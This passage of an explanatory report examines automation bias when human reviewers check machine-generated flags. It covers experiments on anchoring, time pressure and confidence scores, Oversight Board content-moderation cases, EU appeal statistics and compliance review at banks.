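The second stage was small, with four experts and four interviews, and each expert worked on different interviews with and without suggestions. The effect also varied between experts. The one who reached 330 words a minute agreed with GPT-4 about as much without suggestions (0.60) as with them (0.62). Still, the experts had years of background in the subject, and on average they shifted in the same direction as the online workers.

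### Deliberately wrong suggestions

Planting mistakes is a better way to find out whether people catch them. *Bias in the Loop* did this with 2,784 online workers, who checked figures that an AI had supposedly copied from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. The task had right answers, and the researchers had written the AI's suggestions themselves. Every participant saw suggestions, so the experiment can't show how much worse people did because of them, but it does show which mistakes they caught.

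Participants caught 82% of simple slips, such as a mistyped digit, and about 77% of figures taken from the table but for the wrong year or type of emission. They caught only 31% of mistakes that could be spotted only by understanding the rules for what counted. They spent about 54 seconds on wrong suggestions and 55 on correct ones.

A wrong threat flag usually resembles the third kind of mistake. When a student writes "I'll kill him" in a joke about lunch, the reviewer can see the exact words, but to reject the flag they have to understand what counts as a threat and apply that to the joke.

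Seeing three wrong suggestions at the start did not make people noticeably more cautious than seeing three right ones. Their general attitude to AI mattered more. People who had said in a survey a week earlier that they were wary of AI rejected more correct suggestions than enthusiasts did, but they caught more wrong ones and were more accurate overall. Participants who had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion rejected fewer suggestions. A moderation screen that asks for a reason when someone dismisses a flag, but not when they confirm it, may have the same effect.

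A model that reviews another model's labels can be swayed by them too. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) describes a test on 441 samples from a system that checks messaging campaigns for prohibited content. An older model had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, corrected 21.6% of those mistakes when it judged the samples without the old label and 11.3% when its instructions included it. On the remaining samples, its accuracy fell from 76% to 68% when the researchers deliberately gave it a false label.

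### Answering first

One alternative is to ask for the person's judgment before showing the machine's. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on guessing facts about speakers from what they say in several languages, used this method because of Choi and Schroeder's findings. Its annotators labelled more than 10,000 items and saw the model's answers only after making their own initial judgments. An expert then reviewed a set of items chosen mainly for disagreement.

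The model was still useful for reminding the human annotators of inferences they had missed, for instance that someone who says "This doesn't look vegetarian!" in Italian may well be a vegetarian. *WhoSaidIt* did not include a group that saw the labels first, so its results can't show how much bias the method prevented.

An experiment with numbers gives more direct evidence about order. In *Bias by Necessity* (2026), participants read background information and then estimated a quantity. Some saw a misleadingly high or low number before the background, and others saw it afterwards. The average gap between a person's estimate and the misleading number was 51% of the gap between that number and the truth when the number came first, and 68% when it came after the background. Estimates were therefore further from the number when people saw it later, though it probably still influenced them. Unlike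 the annotators in *WhoSaidIt*, these participants had not committed to an estimate before they saw the number, and a label on a message may not affect people the way a number does.

Having reviewers judge each message before they see the machine's label would also cost more in a threat queue than in a research project, because supervisors would have to mix in unflagged messages, as they would for blind re-review, and pay people to read them.

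### From paid annotators to threat reviewers

Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that online workers may be especially easy to influence, and that people who know the subject or the community might be influenced less. Choi's results with four experts give some reason to doubt that knowing the subject helps much, but a school counsellor who knows the student has information that none of these annotators had.

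Labels shifted judgments most in tasks where reasonable people disagree even without a label. They can disagree about whether a message sounds menacing, for example, while whether the sender has a gun and a date in mind is closer to a matter of fact. A label is therefore likely to have the most influence on messages whose tone is in doubt.

In most of the experiments the machine was also right fairly often, so participants had reason to find its suggestions helpful. The results could be a poor guide to how people act when most alarms are false, as they are for the security officer Axelsson imagined.

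An annotator who misjudged a tweet harmed nobody. A threat reviewer who is afraid of dismissing a real threat could rely more on the label or read more carefully, and experiments without consequences can't show which effect is stronger.

The annotators also had no time limit. Schroeder's spent about a minute or more on 100 words, while Gaggle's contractors described having 12 seconds per flag, regardless of length.

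## Experiments on time pressure, confidence scores and ways to slow acceptance

Schroeder's online workers moved towards GPT-4's labels even without time pressure. Reviewers with a quota have less chance to disagree, and several researchers have tried to measure how much less by giving people machine advice under a time limit. Their tasks range from examining tissue samples to solving logic puzzles, so the results indicate the direction of the effect better than its size in a message queue.

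### Ten seconds with the machine's answer

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 people who work in pathology, most with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. They judged 20 images unaided and, two weeks later, judged the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, a ten-second countdown ran on half of the images. The AI's estimates were very accurate for about half of the 20 images and often far off for the rest.

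Time pressure raised the experts' average error from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points when they worked alone. With the AI's estimate, their average error was 11.7 points without the countdown and 12.2 with it. Experts under time pressure therefore did better with the AI than without it, although practice may explain some of the gain, since the AI round always came second.

The hurried experts also relied more on the AI, moving on average 54% of the way from their own earlier estimate to the AI's, compared with 48% when they had time. An expert who first estimated 20% and then saw the AI's estimate of 60% would end up at about 42% in a hurry and 39% otherwise.

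To find out when this did damage, the researchers counted how often an expert first put a sample on the correct side of 25%, the minimum that one kind of DNA test requires, and then moved to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. This happened in 19 of 280 judgments with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. The mistakes made under the countdown were larger, off by 28 points on average compared with 19, but with so few cases the difference could easily be due to chance.

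Researchers disagree about how settled the link between time pressure and reliance on automation is. *Offloading Score* (2026) describes an experiment that gave programmers either one hour or four to finish a task with AI tools, and treats the link as robust enough to check a new measure of reliance. Rosbach and colleagues call the earlier findings mixed and cite one study in which people relied on automation less when time was short.

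### Wrong advice and right advice

Accepting more advice under time pressure is a mistake only when the advice is wrong. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment that separates accepting more advice from accepting wrong advice fairly well. In it, 47 online workers used ten facts about each student, such as past failures and hours of study, to predict whether the student would pass a class. An AI's prediction was on the screen. The workers had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each student and couldn't move on early.

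The researchers had reversed eight of the AI's correct predictions, choosing cases where a trained person had good reason to disagree. Workers accepted 52% of these errors when they had ten seconds and 33% when they had 25. On the other 28 predictions, three quarters of which were right, they agreed with the AI about 90% of the time with either time limit. So workers used the extra time mostly to catch errors they were able to recognise. The estimated effect of the extra time is imprecise, and the data are compatible with an effect close to zero or one nearly twice as large.

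Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, used a made-up medical task in which people chose a medicine for a sick alien by applying a set of rules. In their second experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with no timer or with two on screen, one for the whole session and one for the recommended 60 seconds per alien. Some had no help, some saw the AI's recommendation at the start, some saw it only after giving their own answer, and a fourth group got a mixture. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time. The last column below shows how often people followed its other recommendations, which were wrong or second-best.

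| Help and timing | Seconds per alien | Accuracy | Poor advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help, no timer | 86 | 66% | – |
| No help, timers | 44 | 51% | – |
| Advice first, no timer | 76 | 77% | 41% |
| Advice first, timers | 41 | 74% | 59% |
| Own answer first, no timer | 79 | 79% | 36% |
| Own answer first, timers | 55 | 76% | 44% |

Under time pressure, people who saw the advice first followed far more poor advice, but their accuracy fell by only three points, compared with fifteen for people without help. Deferring to a machine that is usually useful is a sensible way to cope with a shortage of time, but not when most of the machine's output is wrong, as it is in a queue of rare threats.

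An earlier version of the experiment, with 159 people, switched the timers on and off every five minutes and found no clear rise in reliance on poor advice, apparently because people who had worked against the clock stayed quick after the timer was turned off. If reviewers behave the same way, relaxing a quota for an afternoon may not bring back careful reading.

Taking more time has had more mixed effects when people chose to do so than when an experimenter set the time. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants who deliberated longer rejected more wrong advice but also more right advice. Higher stakes slowed participants down and showed signs of making them more likely to defer to the AI when it was wrong. This is limited evidence that a reviewer's fear of dismissing a real threat may not protect against accepting a wrong label.

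### What a confidence score does

Many review screens show a confidence score beside the label, such as 94%. It is well calibrated if flags with that score are right 94% of the time. A calibrated score lets a reviewer skim the strong flags and spend more time on the weak ones. Rastogi's team assumed that more time improves people's decisions where the AI is unsure but worsens them where it is confident, because extra thought can lead people to reject good advice. Under that assumption, they worked out that the best policy is to spend the minimum allowed time on confident predictions and the rest on doubtful ones.

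They tested the policy on 479 online workers with the same student task, this time hiding three useful facts from the AI so that workers had information it lacked. Workers got 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high. One group also saw the AI's confidence labeled "low" or "high".

The words about the AI's uncertainty helped when the AI was both unsure and wrong. Workers who saw them were right in 43.8% of these cases, compared with 37.5% for workers who had the same timing but no words. People who never saw the AI's predictions got 61.8% right, so by that measure, telling people the AI was unsure undid only about a quarter of the harm done by showing them its answer. Overall accuracy was between 61% and 62% in every group of people, including the one with no AI.

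The AI gave each of its 20 confident predictions at least a 75% chance of being right, but only 70% were right. Because of this poor calibration, workers had the least time for six wrong predictions. More time might not have helped, because people working without the AI got only about 30% of those six right.

Threat scores can be much further off than this, because calibration depends on the base rate. Suppose a company calibrates its software on a collection in which half the messages are threats, so that a score of 90% means nine threats for every harmless message. If a school then scans messages of which one in 100 is a threat, and the messages otherwise look the same, the odds fall by a factor of 99. A score of 90% now means nine threats for every 99 harmless messages, or about an 8% chance that a message is a threat. A reviewer who sees "90%" and has 12 seconds to decide will reasonably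 stop reading the message.

A vendor's warning that its model is experimental probably has little effect on reviewers, so it is unlikely to replace a good confidence score. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested a similar kind of description with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each person had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. An algorithm or a human analyst then usually offered an opinion, and the person could change the answer. The researchers described some advisers as having "undergone extensive testing and training" and others as still being tested. The better description made people only about two percentage points more likely to switch to an algorithm's answer.

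### Who defers

Experience with AI had a larger effect in the same experiment. Horowitz and Kahn combined people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and use of it into one index. People at the bottom of the index switched after an algorithm's advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. On familiarity alone, the figures were 19%, 29% and 22%. The researchers think that a little knowledge gives people confidence in AI without teaching them its limits.

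Few people were near the top of the index, so the curve is least certain there. The adviser was sometimes right, so a switch could be a correction, and the switching rates don't show whether people with more experience ended up with better answers.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, came closer to that question by giving the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Compared with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, the cadets were less prone to automation bias and better at matching their trust to the advice. The cadets learn about AI and military decisions in their course, but they also chose an army career, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the training from differences in who signs up.

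Experience in the job also seems to help. Among the pathologists in Rosbach's study, those with more years in the field relied less on the AI, which is a reason to worry about contractors whose training consists of a slideshow and a quiz.

Distrusting a machine can also be deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it.

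### Threats that reviewers seldom see

People searching for something are more likely to miss it if it rarely appears. Psychologists call this the rarity effect, or prevalence effect, and have reported it in people checking X-ray images of luggage for weapons and in people screening email for malicious messages. In a threat queue, the label makes a reviewer readier to confirm a message as a threat, but a long run of harmless messages makes them readier to dismiss it.

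Boredom is one cause, but a fully attentive reviewer could show the effect too. Suppose a reviewer confirms 80% of real threats and 20% of wrong flags when half of the flags are real. As threats become rarer, this reviewer should require more evidence before confirming a flag, if the goal is to be right as often as possible. In signal detection theory, the criterion that gives the most right answers is ln[(1 − p)/p] divided by the reviewer's sensitivity (1.68 here), where p is the share of flags that are real and ln is the natural logarithm.

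| Share of flags that are real | Best criterion for accuracy | Real threats confirmed | Wrong flags confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0 | 80% | 20% |
| 1 in 10 | 1.31 | 32% | 1.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 2.73 | 3% | 0.02% |

In the last row, the reviewer dismisses nearly every threat. Real reviewers are unlikely to go that far, particularly if they worry about missing something, but a manager who rates them on accuracy alone rewards them for moving in that direction. If Scott's estimate is right, Gaggle's contractors worked under the conditions in the last row.

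Planting known threats in the queue might counter this. Adding 100 of them to a queue of 1,000 flagged messages, ten of which are real threats, would raise the share of threats from 1% to 10% and add 10% to the reading. The same imaginary reviewer would then confirm about a third of the genuine threats instead of 3%, but would also wrongly confirm about 16 harmless messages. These figures are calculated, and real reviewers may not adjust so neatly.

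### What it costs to slow people down

The crudest way to slow acceptance is to lock the screen for a while. In Rastogi's first experiment, an extra 15 seconds per item cut the acceptance of planted errors by 19 percentage points. Over 1,000 flags, that delay would add a little over four hours. If 100 of the flags are wrong and as easy to catch as the planted errors, reviewers would catch 19 more of them, at about 13 minutes of added time each. If 990 are wrong, they would catch about 188 more, at about 80 seconds each. The delay is therefore a better use of reviewers' time when most flags are false alarms.

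In an experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, having people answer before they saw the machine's verdict cut the share of poor advice they followed under time pressure from 59% to 44%. They also took 14 seconds longer per puzzle, an increase of about a third. Without time pressure there was no clear benefit. The method may help some people more than others. People who relied heavily on the AI early in the session continued to do so, and on hard puzzles under time pressure they were right 55% of the time when they saw the advice first and 70% when they answered first. This last result comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs repeating. If it holds up, a company could reserve the slower screen for reviewers who confirm most of its planted errors.

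Having a second person read every flag doubles the reading work. Suppose reviewers each confirm 80% of real threats and 20% of wrong flags, and make their mistakes independently. If two reviewers must both confirm a flag, 64% of real threats and 4% of wrong flags pass review. If a third reviewer settles disagreements, about 90% of real threats and 10% of wrong flags pass, and each flag takes 2.3 readings on average. But people who see the same label tend to make the same mistakes, and adding a second crew member made no difference in Skitka's study, so the second reading should be blind.

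Requiring reviewers to write reasons is harder to defend. Someone who types 40 words a minute needs about 22 seconds for a 15-word sentence, nearly twice the time Gaggle's contractors had to review a whole flag. In the experiment with emissions tables, having to type corrections discouraged people from rejecting suggestions, so a company that requires reasons should at least require them when reviewers confirm a flag. A hurried reviewer can still copy the reason from the label.

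Planting two wrong flags in every 100 adds only 2% to the reading. Rastogi's team used planted errors to measure how often people deferred to the AI, and kept the number low because they feared that workers who noticed too many errors would stop trusting it. There is less evidence that planting errors makes people more careful, since early mistakes made little difference in the emissions experiment.

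In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people who read a language model's explanation of the AI's prediction followed the AI more often than people who saw only the prediction. Much of the increase came in cases where the AI was wrong, and people's accuracy did not meaningfully improve. The most aggressively persuasive explanations also made people much slower.

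Professional moderators did better with a plainer kind of explanation. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) recruited 25 experienced moderators from Snapchat, whose parent company employed several of the researchers. Each moderator judged 2,400 posts. A third of the posts came with no explanation, and a third came with the general rule the post supposedly broke. The remaining third had the relevant words marked, with notes on why they mattered, for instance that one phrase named the target and another compared it to something less than human. A tenth of the posts were harmless, and another tenth broke the rules but came with a wrong explanation.

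The moderators took about 18 seconds per post. The general rule did not change their speed, and most of them said they looked at it only when in doubt. The marked words saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4%. Neither the rule nor the marked words changed accuracy significantly, even on the harmless posts, so there was no sign that the marking led moderators to confirm wrong flags.

This result is reassuring about trained moderators who know the policy and have no countdown on the screen. It is weaker evidence about a queue in which nearly every flag is wrong, because nine in ten of these posts did break the rules. Moderators also said they sometimes still had to read the whole post to understand the marked words. The time saved over 300 posts is less than seven minutes, which a company could let moderators use for difficult cases or take back by raising the quota.

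## Content moderators who uphold wrong automated removals

The Snapchat moderators in an experiment on explanations were judging posts for researchers. The best public evidence of how moderators handle live posts comes from Facebook and Instagram. Their owner, Meta, created and funds the Oversight Board, a panel to which users can appeal after Meta has turned them down. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts but not its policy recommendations. For each case, the Board asks Meta what the software did and who looked at the post, and it publishes most of the answers.

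### How a post comes down

Meta's software finds posts partly by using a classifier, a model trained on earlier examples. The classifier estimates how likely a new post is to break a rule such as the ban on hate speech. Meta may then delete the post automatically or send it to a reviewer, who decides.

The other method is matching. Meta keeps banks of images and other media that its reviewers have already judged, and software converts each item into a hash, a string of data used to recognise copies. In the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), Meta explained that a match can lead to deletion, a warning screen or no action, depending on the bank's settings. The software can check new uploads or search old posts. A bank can also provide guidance to a reviewer looking at a banked item, which amounts to a label-first design.

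A user whose post is removed can appeal, and another moderator may then review it. According to the Oversight Board's 2021 decision *Wampum belt*, Meta did not tell that moderator that the user had contested a decision, or what the decision was, because it believed this information would bias the review. Meta's appeal process was therefore already close to blind re-review, although both reviewers worked from the same rules.

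### Two reviewers and a wampum belt

In August 2021, an Indigenous artist in North America posted a picture of a wampum belt, a traditional art form in which woven shells record stories and agreements. The belt was about the unmarked graves found that May at a former residential school in Kamloops, British Columbia. Its title, "Kill the Indian / Save the Man", quoted the army officer who founded the first federal boarding school for Indigenous children in the United States. The artist wrote that the "sole purpose is to bring awareness to this horrific story".

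One classifier was not very confident that the post was hate speech, but another predicted that many people might see it, so the system sent it to a person. A reviewer in the Asia-Pacific region removed it that day, when it had more than 4,000 views and no user had reported it. On appeal, a second reviewer in the same region also called it hate speech. Meta restored the post only after the Board selected the case.

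This case was hard for software to judge, and Meta had arranged for human review, but both reviewers got it wrong. It isn't clear that the flag influenced them, since they might have read "Kill the Indian" literally without one. Meta could not explain the two mistakes because its moderators do not record their reasons.

Meta's internal guidance probably contributed. It told moderators to err on the side of removing hate speech when the user's intent was unclear, and warned that even a clear statement of intent would not always be enough. A moderator who read the artist's explanation could still have thought removal was safer. The Board also suspected that moderators lacked time and training, and that reviewers in Asia might know less about the oppression of Indigenous people in North America. Meta replied that nobody needed to know the history, because the explanation was in the post.

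The Board asked Meta to test whether moderators do better when they know that a user has contested the decision. Meta (2023) described a 2018 experiment that told moderators this and also gave users a text box to defend their posts. Only 2% of what users wrote supported overturning the decision, and much of the rest was anger or disagreement with the rules. Because Meta changed more than one thing at a time, the results can't isolate the effect of knowing about the earlier decision. A December 2020 experiment added a menu of reasons for appealing, and its results suggested that context from users could change some outcomes.

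### Seven reviews of three posts

The Oversight Board's *United States posts discussing abortion* (2023) covers three posts that were wrongly removed because of their wording alone, although each also included an image or a link. One user, who opposed abortion, claimed that supporters of abortion rights tell children who might grow up poor, hungry or unloved that "we'll just kill you instead". The other two users mocked a South Carolina proposal to allow the death penalty for people who had abortions. One asked whether the lawmakers believed that "it's wrong to kill so we are going to kill you".

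A classifier for hostile speech sent all three posts to reviewers, again without high confidence. Six of the seven reviewers saw a death threat. Meta later agreed that none of the posts contained one and blamed "human review error".

The way cases reach the Board almost guarantees an error rate as high as six out of seven. When people make the decisions, a harmless post reaches the Board only if one reviewer removes it and at least one more upholds the removal, so three such posts must have had at least six wrong reviews between them. If other reviewers had correctly cleared thousands of similar posts, the Board would never have seen those posts.

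The seventh reviewer correctly cleared one of the South Carolina posts on appeal, but Meta generally requires two reviews to overturn a removal. The post's third reviewer called it a threat, so it stayed down.

Suppose each reviewer independently recognises a harmless post half the time. Appeals would then restore 50% of wrongly removed posts if one favourable review were enough, but 25% if two were required. However, requiring two would also keep more real threats offline. If reviewers misread one real threat in five as a joke, a single review would put 20% of removed threats back online, while two would put back only 4%.

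Meta told the Board that it gave moderators no specific guidance on abortion under its rules against violence. None of the seven moderators worked in the region where the posts appeared. In the earlier case, Meta could not tell the Board whether moderators were less accurate with posts from outside their own region.

Moderators have the same difficulty in other languages. The Board ruled in an earlier case that the Persian protest slogan "Marg bar Khamenei", literally "death to Khamenei", should stay up because of how Iranians use it. Spoken Arabic differs so much between countries that even a fluent reviewer can miss an idiom.

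Platforms may also use software to scan posts in one language more than in another. CDT and ACLU (2023), two American civil liberties organisations, pointed out that Meta already had an Arabic classifier for hostile speech when it launched a Hebrew one. If a company scans 100,000 harmless Arabic posts with a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of them, it gets 1,000 wrong flags. It gets none from the same number of harmless Hebrew posts if no classifier scans them, even if moderators review flags in both languages equally well. CDT and ACLU also thought that the classifier in the abortion cases had been trained too broadly.

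Meta responded to one part of the problem. It told the Board that it had sampled the posts its hostile speech classifier deleted automatically and was testing an end to automatic deletion for the types of post with the most mistakes. It had also adjusted its system to remove fewer jokes in which people threaten their friends, such as a student saying they will kill a friend for eating their lunch.

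### One wrong entry in a bank

In the Colombian cartoon case, by contrast, most reviewers corrected the software's mistake. The cartoon parodied the crest of Colombia's national police, showing three officers beating someone on the ground. A user posted it as a comment in September 2020, during protests over a police killing. Sixteen months later, when the comment had been viewed three times, Meta's software removed it because the cartoon matched an entry in an image bank for criminal organisations.

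Meta said a human reviewer had added the image to the bank by mistake. Two reviewers are supposed to agree before anything enters a bank of this kind, a process Meta calls Dynamic Multi-Review. If Meta followed the process, two people made the same mistake, and the software then repeated it on every copy it found.

Of the 215 users who appealed, 210 won, so moderators caught 98% of the wrong removals that users asked them to look at. The user who took the case to the Board was one of the few who lost. The moderator in that appeal kept the cartoon down, but for inciting violence instead of for breaking the rule on criminal organisations. The change of reason suggests that the moderator looked at the cartoon and didn't just approve the machine's decision.

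Even so, the 210 correct decisions did not remove the cartoon from the bank. The removals and successful appeals had triggered an alert to Meta's engineers, but a month later nobody had acted on it. Meta reversed the remaining removals, including those of users who had never appealed, only after the Board took the case. Meta did not allow the Board to publish the total number of removals, so outsiders can't tell what share of them were reversed on appeal.

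In its response, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, Meta said it was building ways to send such items back for review and had begun testing a "hygiene sweep" that uses appeals to find the causes of wrong removals. This could help more than making each moderator slightly better, because correcting one entry prevents all the removals it would have caused.

### The case for speed, and the cost of disagreeing

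Meta moderates hundreds of millions of posts a month, according to the Board. When the Board asked for a study of how well moderators recognise permitted quotations of hate speech, Meta replied that it had no sample readily available. It does not normally ask moderators why they clear a post, because this would take extra time and fewer posts would get human review.

That is a fair argument, because Snapchat's moderators spent 18 seconds on each post, and even a ten-second note would increase that time by more than half.

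Some reported posts get no human review. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) describes a pornographic AI-generated image of an Indian public figure that a user reported on Instagram. The report closed automatically after 48 hours without anyone looking at it, and so did the appeal. Meta removed the image after the Oversight Board took up the case.

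Delay can also do harm while a post is spreading. The wampum belt post got more than 4,000 views in about a day, and a real threat could have spread as quickly. The cartoon got three views in 16 months, so reviewers could have taken longer to decide on it.

A company can learn a lot without slowing down every review. The Board suggested that Meta share data on perhaps 500 posts from Facebook and 500 from Instagram. Reading 1,000 posts for two minutes each takes about 33 hours. The work would take longer than that because, as Meta pointed out, experts have to agree on the right answers, but they would only have to do this for the sample.

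Meta measures wrong removals by comparing moderation decisions with those of expert reviewers. Companies can score individual moderators against a similar answer key, which may discourage moderators from disagreeing with it. Suppose a manager checks 100 of a moderator's decisions and expects 95 to match the key. A moderator who usually makes four careless mistakes can disagree with the key only once and still meet the target. If the moderator thinks a post is satire but expects it to be marked as a threat in the key, removing it is better for their score.

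Pressure to match an answer key is useful if the key is good, and careful experts who have read the whole post can make a good one. A key based on what most moderators decide is much riskier. Two of the three moderators who reviewed the South Carolina post got it wrong, so scoring by majority would have counted the only correct review as a mistake. Meta did not require the third moderator to write down a reason, so the other two had no argument to learn from. McElligott had a similar problem at Gaggle, where managers compared moderators' judgments with their own opinions.

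### What overturned decisions can show

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users the right to complain to a platform about its decision and then take the dispute to an independent body. One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, published figures in its *Transparency Report* (2026). Other figures come from the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), a document in the files of the Danish parliament, the Folketinget, and Maynard's blog post *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, which adds up figures from the largest platforms' reports.

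| Who decided | Period | Cases | Overturned | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta and TikTok, on their own removals | Second half of 2024 | Over 16 million | Almost 35% | Folketinget |
| Large platforms that disclosed outcomes | Second half of 2025 | 45.3 million | 39% | Maynard |
| Independent bodies | First half of 2025 | Over 1,800 | 52% of closed cases | European Commission |
| Appeals Centre, on removed posts it could read | April 2025 to March 2026 | Nearly 600 | 52% | Appeals Centre Europe |
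| Appeals Centre, on posts left up that it could read | April 2025 to March 2026 | Over 2,100 | 63% | Appeals Centre Europe |

A platform can have a third or half of its appealed removals overturned while getting a much smaller share of its decisions wrong, because people are more likely to appeal when they believe a removal was a mistake. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 50 of them wrongly. If 40% of the users whose posts were wrongly removed appeal and 2% of the others do, there will be 20 valid appeals and 19 invalid ones. A perfect reviewer would overturn 51% of the appealed removals, although only 5% of all removals were wrong.

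Meta reported that in the first quarter of 2023 it removed or covered 12.4 million Facebook posts under its rules on violence and later restored about 315,000, or 2.5%. On Instagram it restored about 1.2%. These percentages probably leave out many mistakes, because some users never appeal and some moderators reject valid appeals, as they did with the abortion posts.

A low overturn rate can be misleading. Maynard found that YouTube reversed 9.6% of the complaints it decided, while TikTok reversed 46.2%. YouTube also suspended 1.5 million users for making "manifestly unfounded" complaints, so it may receive more hopeless appeals or may just be stricter with appeals.

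TikTok's figures are especially hard to reconcile. TikTok (2025) claimed 99.2% accuracy for the 27.8 million items it removed in the EU in the first half of 2025, which would leave about 220,000 mistakes. In the following half-year, it reversed roughly 7 million decisions after complaints. The two figures are not directly comparable, because complaints can also concern suspended accounts and other restrictions, and the number of removals may have grown. Social Media Today reports that, for a period ending in December 2025, TikTok said automated systems had acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review and that 97.6% of those decisions had been "confirmed as correct".

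Independent bodies can give an outside opinion only when they can see the post. In 72% of the cases that the Appeals Centre decided, the platform failed to supply the content, so the Centre ruled for the user by default. Platforms lost about 88% of all decided cases, compared with 59% of those in which someone read the content. Maynard found that platforms lost 85.5% of disputes before all such bodies in the second half of 2025, and wondered whether stronger cases or platforms' lenient review of their own decisions explained it. Default rulings probably explain much of that rate.

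The Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute* explains that the Appeals Centre began with a grant from the trust that administers the Oversight Board. The grant does not seem to have made the Centre lenient with Meta, since it overturned 55% of the Facebook removals whose content it could read.

In one of the Centre's recent cases, a TikTok user in Romania had lost an account for hate speech in 2025. The Centre found that the post did not degrade anyone from a protected group, and TikTok accepted the decision. In another case, Facebook removed a Czech photographer's artistic nude even though the nipples were blurred, as Meta's rules require. The photographer submitted the dispute in December 2025, and Facebook restored the picture in March 2026. The Centre does not say whether moderators had confirmed either mistake.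 Its decisions take 65 days on average, and by then few people are likely to be looking for the post.

### Meta after January 2025

In January 2025, Meta announced steps to allow more speech. In its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta reported that mistakes in the United States fell during the year and that it used automated systems in a more targeted way. It also introduced worldwide figures on the precision of its enforcement. Meta invested further in Dynamic Multi-Review, according to its *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*.

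Meta can raise its precision by removing fewer doubtful posts, which would have spared the artist and the people arguing about abortion. But precision doesn't measure how many real threats stay online. A study by the group Digitalt Ansvar, cited in the Danish Ministry of Higher Education and Science's *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed*, found that Meta had cut moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74% during 2025 because of its policy changes.

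In disputes over violence and crime on several platforms, the Appeals Centre overturned 138 of 183 decisions by moderators or software to leave posts up, and 12 of 20 decisions to take them down. Users chose which disputes to bring, so these figures can't show whether platforms more often leave up posts that break the rules or remove posts that don't.

Both companies now employ fewer moderators in the EU. Meta's number fell from about 7,700 in March 2026 to roughly 5,900 that summer as the company moved work to AI, Drecksler (2026) reports in a trade newsletter. Drecksler's *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026) puts TikTok's number at 3,738, down from 6,354 in October 2024. TikTok's software made 94.1% of about 104 million removals in the first half of 2026 with no human review, according to the same source.

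No moderator has confirmed the machine's decision for most posts that TikTok removes. A person will read one of these posts only if the user appeals, and perhaps not even then. Meta's users may find it difficult to appeal at all. The European Commission has preliminarily found that Meta's procedures for challenging moderation decisions do not comply with the Digital Services Act, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*.

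## Queues where reviewers dismiss most flags

The moderators in the Oversight Board's cases wrongly confirmed flags. Reviewers at banks and brokers dismiss nearly everything the software sends them, and regulators have fined firms whose reviewers dismissed messages they should have stopped. Staff at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, banned a flagged account but did not tell the police, and the account's owner later killed eight people.

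### Staff messages at banks and brokers

American brokers must supervise what their staff write to customers. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's self-regulatory body, sets no fixed percentage for firms that read a random sample of messages. FINRA's *Department of Enforcement vs. Thaddeus J. North* (2017) explains that the amount must be reasonable for the firm's size and business. Many firms also use software that archives every email and chat and flags some for a compliance reviewer.

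The older kind of software uses a lexicon, a list of suspicious words and phrases. If "guarantee" is on the list, the software will flag a broker who guarantees that a customer's money will double, and also one who writes, "I guarantee I'll be late for lunch." Some firms now use language models, which can take account of the surrounding conversation.

A-Team Insight's *New White Paper* summarises interviews with senior compliance and technology executives at 16 firms, including investment banks, brokers and hedge funds. Saifr, a vendor in this market, paid for the research and stood to benefit from findings that existing systems work badly. The executives consistently said that more than 90% of flags were false, and some put the figure at 99%.

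One large institution scanned about 5.5 million messages a day and flagged 0.1% of them, or 5,500. If 95% of those flags were false, reviewers would have to find 275 real problems among 5,225 harmless messages. At two minutes per flag, the review would take 23 people working eight hours a day. One executive said that "very smart people are reviewing very boring output."

These percentages probably come from the reviewers' own decisions, so a real problem that a reviewer wrongly dismissed would count as a false flag. The executives also said that reviewers and managers spent 40% to 60% of their time on false flags. Since over 90% of flags are false, reviewers probably handle each false flag much faster than a real problem, although the comparison is rough because managers have other duties.

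One firm cut its flags from about 900,000 to 16,000 by tuning a language model. At two minutes per flag, review time would fall from 30,000 hours to about 530. But if one in 10,000 of the removed flags was correct, the firm missed about 88 real problems. It would have to read a sample of the removed flags to estimate how many were correct.

Raymond James, a large American broker, paid a $2 million fine in 2017 partly because it had not done this kind of check. FINRA found that the firm did not regularly test its lexicon and had concentrated on reducing false flags. The firm also had too few people on its review team, even as the number of emails grew.

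### Closing flags without reading them

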